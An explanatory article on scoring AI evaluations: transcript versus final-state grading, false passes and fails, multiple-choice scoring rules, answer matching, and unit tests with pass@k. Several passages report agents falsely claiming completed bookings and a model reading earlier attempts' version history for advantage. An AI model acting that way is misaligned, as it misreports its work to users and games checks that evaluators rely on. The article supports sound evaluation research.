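# How AI evaluations are scored, from matching answers to checking the state an agent leaves behind

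## What a grader sees and how it can be wrong

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task, records what the system does, and applies a rule that turns the record into a score. Developers rely on these scores to choose which version of a model to release, and outsiders rely on them to compare products or judge what AI can do. For a multiple-choice question, the rule may only need to compare the chosen letter with a stored one. A rule for a system that books flights or repairs software is harder to write, because it has to establish whether the work was done, and the system's own report is weak evidence of that.

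### The parts of an evaluation

A task is a single piece of work with fixed inputs and conditions for success. An attempt is one run of a system on one task. Language models, the text-producing programs behind most current AI systems, behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often run the system several times on each task and report the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that pass. A grader turns an attempt into a verdict or a score, and can be a few lines of code, another language model or a person. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with their graders.

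A grader can use two kinds of evidence, the transcript and the final state. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the messages, the system's calls to other software (tool calls), their results, and any recorded reasoning. The final state is the condition of the environment when the attempt ends, such as the files on a disk or the rows in a database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, draws the same distinction but calls an attempt a "trial" and the final state the "outcome".

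A task is agentic when it takes many steps, needs tools and changes something in an environment. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, similarly describes agentic evaluations by their tool use and long tasks. An agent, the system that does such a task, consists of a model and a scaffold, the loop of prompts and tools that lets the model act. Its score measures the model and scaffold together. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives an extreme example from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one environment without a scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-made one.

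Agents act inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds the files, tools and data for the task. Isolation also keeps attempts independent of one another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The evaluation harness is the software that starts the tasks, records the transcripts, calls the graders and adds up the scores.

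### One booking, three graders

Anthropic's guide illustrates the two kinds of evidence with an agent that books flights. The agent may end the conversation by saying "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

Three graders could score this task. A string match searches the agent's last message for the words "has been booked". A language model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task. A query looks for the reservation in the airline's database. The agent writes the same closing sentence in both columns of the table, and only the database differs.

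| Grader | The reservation exists | No reservation exists |
|---|---|---|
| String match on the last message | Pass, correctly | Pass, wrongly |
| Model that reads the transcript | Pass, in most cases | Fail if the model notices that no booking call succeeded; pass if it trusts the closing message |
| Database query | Pass, correctly | Fail, correctly |

The string match gives both columns the same score because the text it searches is identical in both. It can also wrongly fail an agent that makes the reservation and then writes "You're on the 9:40 to Denver", because the expected words are missing.

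The model grader has more evidence, because the transcript normally contains the booking call and the reply to it. A careful reader could tell from these what happened, but the models tested in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) mostly could not. Advani used public transcripts from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 45% of 393 failed airline attempts, the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action that the database did not show. Advani then asked five language models to distinguish such false claims, across all three businesses, from real successes. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a grader finds a random false claim more suspicious than a random success, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, and providing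 the full task specification did not help. Confident closing language made the graders more likely to believe that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The database query gives the right verdict in both columns, as long as it checks the right records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a booking site without taking the page snapshot that would have shown whether the reservation had gone through. The agent told the user that the booking was complete and added both flights to the user's calendar. A query to the airline's records would show whether the flights were booked, but a query to the calendar would return them either way.

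The stored goal can be wrong too. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, had a language model play the customer and compared the final database with a goal written in advance. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined one attempt in which the agent correctly refused several improper requests and offered a new $186 booking instead. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to book. The goal for that task was an unchanged database, so the comparison could not detect the missing booking and would have failed the agent for making it.

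Anthropic's guide divides graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid work in a form its writer didn't foresee. Models handle open-ended output better, but their verdicts can change from run to run, and evaluators need to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts supply that judgement, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators choose the type of grader separately from the evidence it examines, since code, people and models with the right tools can all search a transcript or query a database. A task can also have several graders, with a rule that all must pass or that their weighted scores must reach a threshold.

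### False passes and false fails

A grader can pass an attempt that did not do the task, which is a false pass, or fail one that did, which is a false fail. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls these errors over-acceptance and over-rejection when they concern a single criterion. It is useful to count the two separately because a summary score can hide a shift from one to the other. In that paper's results for one collection of tasks, changing the model inside a grader made no clear difference to F1, a common summary of accuracy, but over-acceptances fell by about 92 per run through the collection and over-rejections rose by 155.

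False fails are easy to mistake for weakness in the system being tested. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Anthropic had a similar experience with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where the stored answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after repairs, though some of the rise came from a less restrictive scaffold.

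Both definitions assume a standard better than the grader, usually careful human judgement, and people can dispute that standard. For example, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic regards that as a limit of the test, but an airline might disagree.

### From error rates to the observed score

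Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts that did the task. Let a be the chance that an attempt passes although it did not do the task, and b the chance that an attempt fails although it did. Passes come from two sources. A share p of the attempts did the task, and a fraction 1 − b of those pass. The remaining share, 1 − p, did not do it, and a fraction a of those pass anyway. The observed pass rate q is the sum:

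q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With p = 0.40, a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, 400 of 1,000 attempts do the task. The grader passes 340 of them and fails 60. It also passes 30 of the 600 attempts that don't do the task, for a total of 370 passes, so q = 0.37. The grader gives 90 wrong verdicts, but the score is only three percentage points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model graders and shows that scores are too high when the true rate p is below a/(a + b) and too low when it is above. With the values above, this threshold is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. An agent with a true rate of 0.10 would score 0.13, and one with a true rate of 0.90 would score 0.77.

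The equation also runs backwards, provided that a + b is less than 1:

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The correction needs estimates of a and b, which come from attempts that both people and the grader have judged, and the human labels cost money. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and the observed score is 0.3, about 200 labelled examples narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten points.

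Published error rates often give the share of passes that are false, whereas a is the share of unsuccessful attempts that the grader passes. In the worked example, 30 of the 370 passes are false, or 8%, while a is 5%. For the agent with a true rate of 0.10, the same grader produces 45 false passes among 130, or 35%. An audit that re-checks only passing attempts measures this share, so its result depends on the agent as well as the grader.

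### When errors fall unequally

If a and b are the same for every agent, grading errors don't change the ranking. The gap between two observed scores is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, so the grader in the example shrinks every difference to 80% of its true size.

Now suppose that agent X truly succeeds in 50% of its attempts and agent Y in 45%. X often finishes tasks in ways the grader's writer did not foresee, so its b is 0.20, while its a is 0.05. Y works in the expected way, so its b is only 0.05, but it also claims success when it has failed, and the grader accepts some of those claims, so its a is 0.10.

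X: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.425

Y: 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.4825

Y leads by almost six points, although X is better by five.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a reversal of this kind. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two model graders put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. For Qwen's answers, the quantity 1 − a − b was 0.38 with the first grader and 0.53 with the second; for Gemma's, it was only 0.09 and 0.18. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points with the first grader and 22 with the second.

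Unequal errors can also come from the harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public table of scores, lists results for the same models under two scaffolds on τ-bench's airline tasks. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, a general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for the benchmark by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how conversations ended. The grader ran only after a formal ending, which the general-purpose scaffold often failed to trigger. Only 51% of its attempts reached the grader, against 98% for the other scaffold, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every attempt by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two scaffolds tied. In the formula, b had been about 0.3 for the general-purpose scaffold and close to zero for the other.

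Most of that gain came from tasks that the benchmark marks as passed whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the customer in those tasks asks for something impossible and the database should stay as it was. A working agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

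A changed ranking alone does not prove that grading errors affected some agents more than others. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade software repairs, stricter tests reject between 10.8% and 23.2% of passes, depending on the agent. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of leaderboard neighbours whose scores differed, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so almost any change of this size reorders them.

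### The order in which the methods arrived

The first graders compared a model's answer with a stored one. From 2021, researchers tested model-written code with unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as required. Model graders and state checks both date from about 2023. Lambert connects the rise of model graders with chat systems, whose open-ended answers had no single stored text to match. State checks, programs that inspect the environment after an attempt, were needed because agents had begun to change databases and websites.

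All of these methods are still in use, often within one benchmark. An attempt at a τ-bench task passes only if the final database matches the goal and the agent's messages contain the required strings. Yao and colleagues say these checks may not be enough, since an agent could pass them after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Zhu and colleagues list two kinds of string matching, a model grader and state checks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

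## Matching answers, 2016 to 2023

A grader that compares a language model's answer with a stored one has to allow for the many ways the model can phrase a correct answer.

### Exact match and word overlap

Two measures from a reading test became the standard for scoring short answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every stored answer is a stretch of the original text. At least two more people marked an answer to each question reserved for testing, so each of those questions has three or more answers.

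The grader removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from the system's answer and the stored answers, and ignores capitalization. Exact match then gives 1 if the system's answer equals any stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

The second measure, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It ignores word order. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the stored answer, and recall (R) is the share of the stored answer's words that the system's answer contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

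F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If a question has several stored answers, the grader computes F1 against each and keeps the highest. It then averages these scores over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two answers on which people differed, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the only stored answer is "monsoon trough" and a system gives the longer phrase. Exact match is 0. After the clean-up removes "the", the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the stored answer, so P = 0.5. Both stored words are in the system's answer, so R = 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or 0.67. If another crowdworker had marked the longer phrase, exact match and F1 would both be 1.

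To measure human performance, the researchers took the second stored answer to each question and graded it against the others. People scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. They lost points mostly by including or leaving out inessential words such as "movement of", and seldom by disagreeing about the answer. On the development set, a separate group of questions, human F1 was 93.9% for dates but 82.4% for verb phrases.

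Token F1 reduces the penalty for extra words, but it treats all words alike. If the stored answer is "guilty", "not guilty" still scores 0.67. BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation that researchers later tried on program code, has a similar weakness.

### Scoring multiple choice

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but a language model produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Evaluators can turn these probabilities into a choice in several ways.

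In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored far lower there than in its own paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between the programs that scored answers to the same questions.

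The original program, from the Berkeley team that built MMLU, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the highest. A model can get credit even if it would have written something else, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's illustration. HELM, an evaluation library from Stanford, requires the text the model generates to be the right letter, so "Zygote" fails. The leaderboard used a third program, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

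| Model | Letter probabilities (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Full-answer probabilities (EleutherAI, January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original program and by 6.6 with HELM, but trailed it by 3.9 when the grader compared full answers. Comparing full answers did not lower every model's score. GPT-NeoX-20B scored well above the chance level of 0.25 with that method, but close to it with the other two. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI's program later changed to match the original, and Hugging Face began to update its leaderboard accordingly.

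Comparing full answers raises a problem of length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and programs usually add up the logarithms:

score = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Each extra token adds a negative number in practice, so long answers tend to lose. If a two-token option totals −3 and a six-token option totals −6, the short option wins. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives −1.5 and −1, so the long option wins instead.

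EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* lists several such adjustments. EleutherAI's own program divides an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes, because two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For three benchmarks, OpenAI instead scored GPT-3's answers by taking the log-probability of each answer with the question and subtracting its log-probability without the question, which measures how much the question made the answer more likely. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. Its alternative computes the probability of each option under an explicit assumption about answer lengths, and had less length bias across the benchmarks tested.

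Synonyms cause another distortion. A model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC" when only one of them is among the options, and a wrong option can then score higher. *Surface Form Competition* corrects for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely that option is in that kind of task before the model is given the question.

Mai and Liang explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that HELM reads the generated letter because many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. That method depends on the model giving a letter, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with only a letter. Their scores differed from the developers' own by up to five points. For example, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, while its developer reported 86.4%.

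Evaluators now usually let the model reason first and then search its reply for the letter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each used a different prompt, and two required a last line with "Answer:" and a letter. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. On such tests, prompt wording seems to matter less for recent reasoning models than it did for earlier models.

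A correct letter remains weak evidence of knowledge, because a system that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can do better than guessing, often answering questions from popular benchmarks after seeing only the options. The ranking of several models changed when they had to write their own answers, which a language model then compared with the stored answers.

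### Right answers that did not match

Requiring written answers prevents lucky guesses among options, but matching those answers to a reference marks many correct ones wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected 12 models' answers to 301 factual questions from the benchmark NQ-Open. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements.

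InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, scored 12.6% by exact match when it received only the question (the "zero-shot" setting), but the human judges accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% with the judges. The samples raised the exact match score by 21 points but the human score by only four, which suggests that they mainly taught the model how to phrase its answers.

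The other models were built for question answering and tended to give short answers. One of these, EMDR², ranked first under exact match, with 53.2%. The judges gave it 73.1%, only eight questions behind InstructGPT with samples.

If exact match passed no wrong answers, these figures give its false-fail rate, b in the formula for observed scores. The rate was 82% for zero-shot InstructGPT and 22% for DPR, a system that copies its answers from documents. Such unequal rates change the ranking of models. Kamalloo and colleagues measured this effect with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between the metric's ranking and the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.23 means exact match put about 41 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the human judges did.

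The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half of these had the same meaning as the stored answer but a different form, such as a fuller name, a synonym or a complete sentence ("Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the stored answer was "1995"). Another 21% answered questions for which the benchmark stored only some of the possible answers. For example, the United States Postal Service is a government monopoly but was not among the stored answers. In 15%, the answer was either more or less specific than the stored one, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong stored answers. For example, the benchmark gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico instead of "Mestizos", an error that better matching could not have fixed.

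A looser rule passes a reply if a stored answer occurs anywhere in it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, applied this rule to four systems based on language models, using about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. The scores were still 14 to 17 points lower than those from human judges. For example, the rule fails a reply that names "Lionel Andrés Messi" if the only stored answer is "Lionel Messi".

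The looser rule also allows false passes, since a reply can mention the stored answer while asserting something else. For ChatGPT-3.5, the judges accepted 73.0% of replies and the rule accepted 57.9%. The two agreed on 80.3% of replies, so about 17% of all replies were false fails and about 2% were false passes.

### Patterns, formats and algebra

A benchmark can store a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, in place of a fixed answer. For example, `(July 4, )?1960` accepts the year with or without the day. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose stored answers are regular expressions. Scoring with these patterns ranked seven models in the same order as human judges did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But the scores were 9.9 points too low on average, because the patterns did not cover every valid form of an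 answer. A system from 2002 scored higher than all seven models on the patterns, whereas the judges rated both versions of InstructGPT above it.

Evaluators can also tell the model where to put its answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced competition problems whose solutions mark the final answer with `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. This lets a program find the answer at the end of a long solution. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used a fixed closing sentence that begins "The final answer is".

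Without such a marker, programs often take the last number in the reply, so they would extract 3 rather than 12 from "She has 12 apples left after 3 days". *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this rule and a language model with human judgement on 400 replies. The model recognised more of the correct answers, but the answers the rule accepted were slightly more likely to be correct.

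After extracting an answer, a scoring program still has to recognise equivalent forms. The 2022 paper on quantitative reasoning first cleaned up each answer, so that "1,000" and "1000" became the same string. It then used SymPy, a program for algebra, to test whether two expressions were equal. Adding the SymPy step raised accuracy on MATH by only about 1%, so the simpler steps were already recognising most of the correct answers.

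These repairs can fail badly when models differ in how they write their answers. Hugging Face's leaderboard required the fixed closing sentence for 1,324 hard MATH problems and marked answers in any other form wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems, when the company changed the grader and rescored all 3,751 models. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in boxes that the old grader could not read. The old grader had also reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to "0" and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

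The new grader, Math-Verify, also rejects some correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a false fail and nobody had to judge the cases by hand. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites in its default setting and 53.8% in another. A much simpler program that only cleans up strings accepted 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. Xin did not measure how often models write such variants, so these percentages are not error rates for a benchmark.

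Xin also found a source of false passes. One grader treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the right answer was smaller.

On real replies to mathematics problems, false fails are much more common than false passes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers, and 78% on a harder set of problems. For example, they failed to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". They accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which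 answers were right, after checking its judgements against people's on 1,000 examples.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reaches the same conclusion about the direction of the errors. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not the false-fail rate b. In mathematics, a pass from a rule-based grader is therefore usually good evidence that the final answer is right, but a fail is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

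### Tasks that end in one short answer

Exact match remains useful when a benchmark's tasks can be designed to have short, unambiguous answers. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions of this kind for AI assistants that can browse the web, open files and run code. One question asks how many people had enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a government website, and the stored answer is 90. The assistant may need many steps to find this number, but the grader only has to check the final answer.

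The prompt requires the assistant to finish with "FINAL ANSWER" and a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, and includes rules on units, articles and abbreviations. The grader cleans up the answer according to its type and then compares it with the stored answer, a method Mialon and colleagues call "quasi exact match". In one of their examples, the grader accepted an amount with a dollar sign although the stored answer had none. Another question requires commas as thousands separators, but its stored answer is "White; 5876", so an answer that follows the instruction can pass only if the clean-up removes the comma.

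This simplicity makes the questions slow to write and check, at about two hours of work each. Two more people answered each question independently, and the designers kept it unchanged only if both their answers matched the writer's. 68% of the questions passed, and the rest were corrected or removed. The wording can also become unnatural, because a question may have to specify the rounding or the version of a web page. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15% correctly.

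Researchers continued to use GAIA as agents improved. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on GAIA's 165 public questions, and the best scored 64.8%. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), which reports on another agent, also used exact match. The current version of *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses 27 GAIA questions to test a small OpenAI model from March 2026. WebArena Verified, a revised benchmark for web agents, has returned to matching answers by type.

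Matching also remains common in mathematics. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) requires a fixed closing phrase, extracts the answer with a regular expression, and compares it with the reference answer as a string, then as a number. Its published pattern stops at the first full stop after the phrase, so it would shorten 3.14 to 3. *Omni-R1* (2026) uses a similar grader to reward a model during training. The grader compares numbers, then mathematical expressions, then text, in that order to avoid false passes.

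GAIA's grader ignores the steps that lead to an answer, because different routes can be correct and Mialon and colleagues saw no simple way to score them. A pass therefore doesn't show that the assistant used the expected abilities. GPT-4 without tools answered some questions for which people had needed the web, mostly because it had memorised the relevant facts. GAIA also leaves out tasks like uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, which change a website instead of producing an answer.

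## Running the code: unit tests as graders

Two correct programs can have almost no text in common, so matching against a stored solution works even worse for programs than for short answers. But a grader can run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

### Similar text, different behaviour

Until 2021, researchers often scored code with BLEU, which measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text and penalises texts that are too short. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When they computed BLEU for Codex's programs, the scores of right and wrong programs for the same problem overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher.

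One problem, for example, asks for a function that decides whether a number n is prime. One wrong program from Codex tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1, which works except that it calls 1 a prime. A correct program rejects numbers below 2, handles even numbers separately, and then tries only odd divisors up to the square root of n. If the stored solution is the wrong program's loop plus a line that rejects numbers below 2, the wrong program shares nearly all its text with the stored solution, while the correct one shares much less.

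### How HumanEval works

HumanEval has 164 Python problems. The model receives a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do, and often a few examples. It writes the rest of the function. The grader then calls the function with inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with the correct ones. The model doesn't see these unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem, and the function has to pass all of them.

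Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from 54 million public projects, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. They ran the programs in a sandbox, since unknown code can damage files or send data elsewhere. The sandbox put a protective layer between each program and the host machine, and a firewall blocked all network traffic the experiment did not need.

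Unit tests check only how a program behaves on a few inputs, so they can accept solutions that look nothing like the stored one. With one attempt per problem, the largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, and GPT-3, a general language model, solved none.

### Several attempts: pass@k

A programmer can ask a model for several versions of a function and keep one that works, so Chen and colleagues also reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

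Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated how often a random group of k of these programs would include a pass. Generating only k programs per problem and counting the problems with at least one pass would give a result that varies a lot from run to run.

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n. A group with no pass must come entirely from the n − c programs that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate for one problem is therefore:

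pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

If fewer than k of the programs for a problem failed, every group of k includes at least one that passed, so the estimate for that problem is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

For example, suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

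Substituting the observed pass rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, the estimate is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. This method is equivalent to drawing five programs and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can count several times.

Two attempts are enough to show the bias. If p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75, and two attempts produce zero, one or two passes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, a weighted average of 0.625, while the formula gives 0, 1 and 1, a weighted average of 0.75. The formula is right on average for any n, because any given group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, and the formula averages over all the groups. With the shortcut, a model can seem to improve just because the evaluator generated more programs. Chen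 and colleagues found that some of the error remained even when n was more than five times k.

Codex's score rose from 28.8% at k = 1 to 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. But a user can match the k = 100 score only if they have the tests and can find the program that passes. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one passing program in 100 for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it passed on only 44.5%. Reliability matters more for an agent that serves customers, and a later measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

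Extra attempts also increase the chance of a false pass. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Its pass@100 on that problem would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87.

### A test suite is a sample of the specification

A specification covers every valid input, but a test suite checks only some of them. Suppose a program gives wrong results on 1% of inputs. If the test inputs were chosen at random, a suite of eight tests would miss the error 92% of the time, and a suite of 764 would miss it about once in 2,000 times.

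Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem, by their count, to 764.1. For each problem, their software, EvalPlus, first prompted ChatGPT with the stored solution to suggest about 30 difficult inputs. It then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. The stored solution supplied the expected results. For about half the problems, the researchers also wrote rules that excluded invalid inputs.

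The added tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the original tests. In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements correctly but then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out in increasing order anyway, so the program passed. When both lists were [6, 8, 1], the program returned the numbers unsorted.

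The table gives the scores of five models with one program per problem, for which the model always chose the most probable next token.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that, across 26 models, pass rates fell by up to 19.3% of their original value at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100. GPT-4 had the largest drop in percentage points, at 12.2.

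If the larger test suite is right, the table also gives the false-pass rate a, the share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted. For GPT-4, the best model, 23.8% of the programs were wrong, including 12.2% that had passed the original tests, so a was 51%. For CodeGen, a was only 8%. A likely reason for the difference is that a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs.

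The false-pass rate was 27% for ChatGPT and 13% for Phind-CodeLlama, which explains why Phind-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT, but its lead is only six problems. When the researchers generated programs with some randomness instead, Phind-CodeLlama led ChatGPT and WizardCoder trailed it at k = 1 with both sets of tests. The added tests clearly lowered the scores, but the evidence that they corrected the ranking is weaker.

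The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues selected a smaller set, averaging about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full set. The smaller set worked mostly because it included tests that had caught wrong programs written by other models. When they chose tests only to run every branch of the stored solution at least once, a common standard in software testing, GPT-4 scored 86.0%.

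The stored solutions also had errors. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164, including 10 with faulty logic. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the mistake. EvalPlus would have failed correct programs if it had used that solution to compute expected results, so the researchers first rewrote and tested all the solutions.

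HumanEval no longer separates the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite it as an example of a saturated benchmark, on which the best systems have nearly identical scores. It also has only 164 problems. At a score of 95%, that gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

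### From a function to a repository

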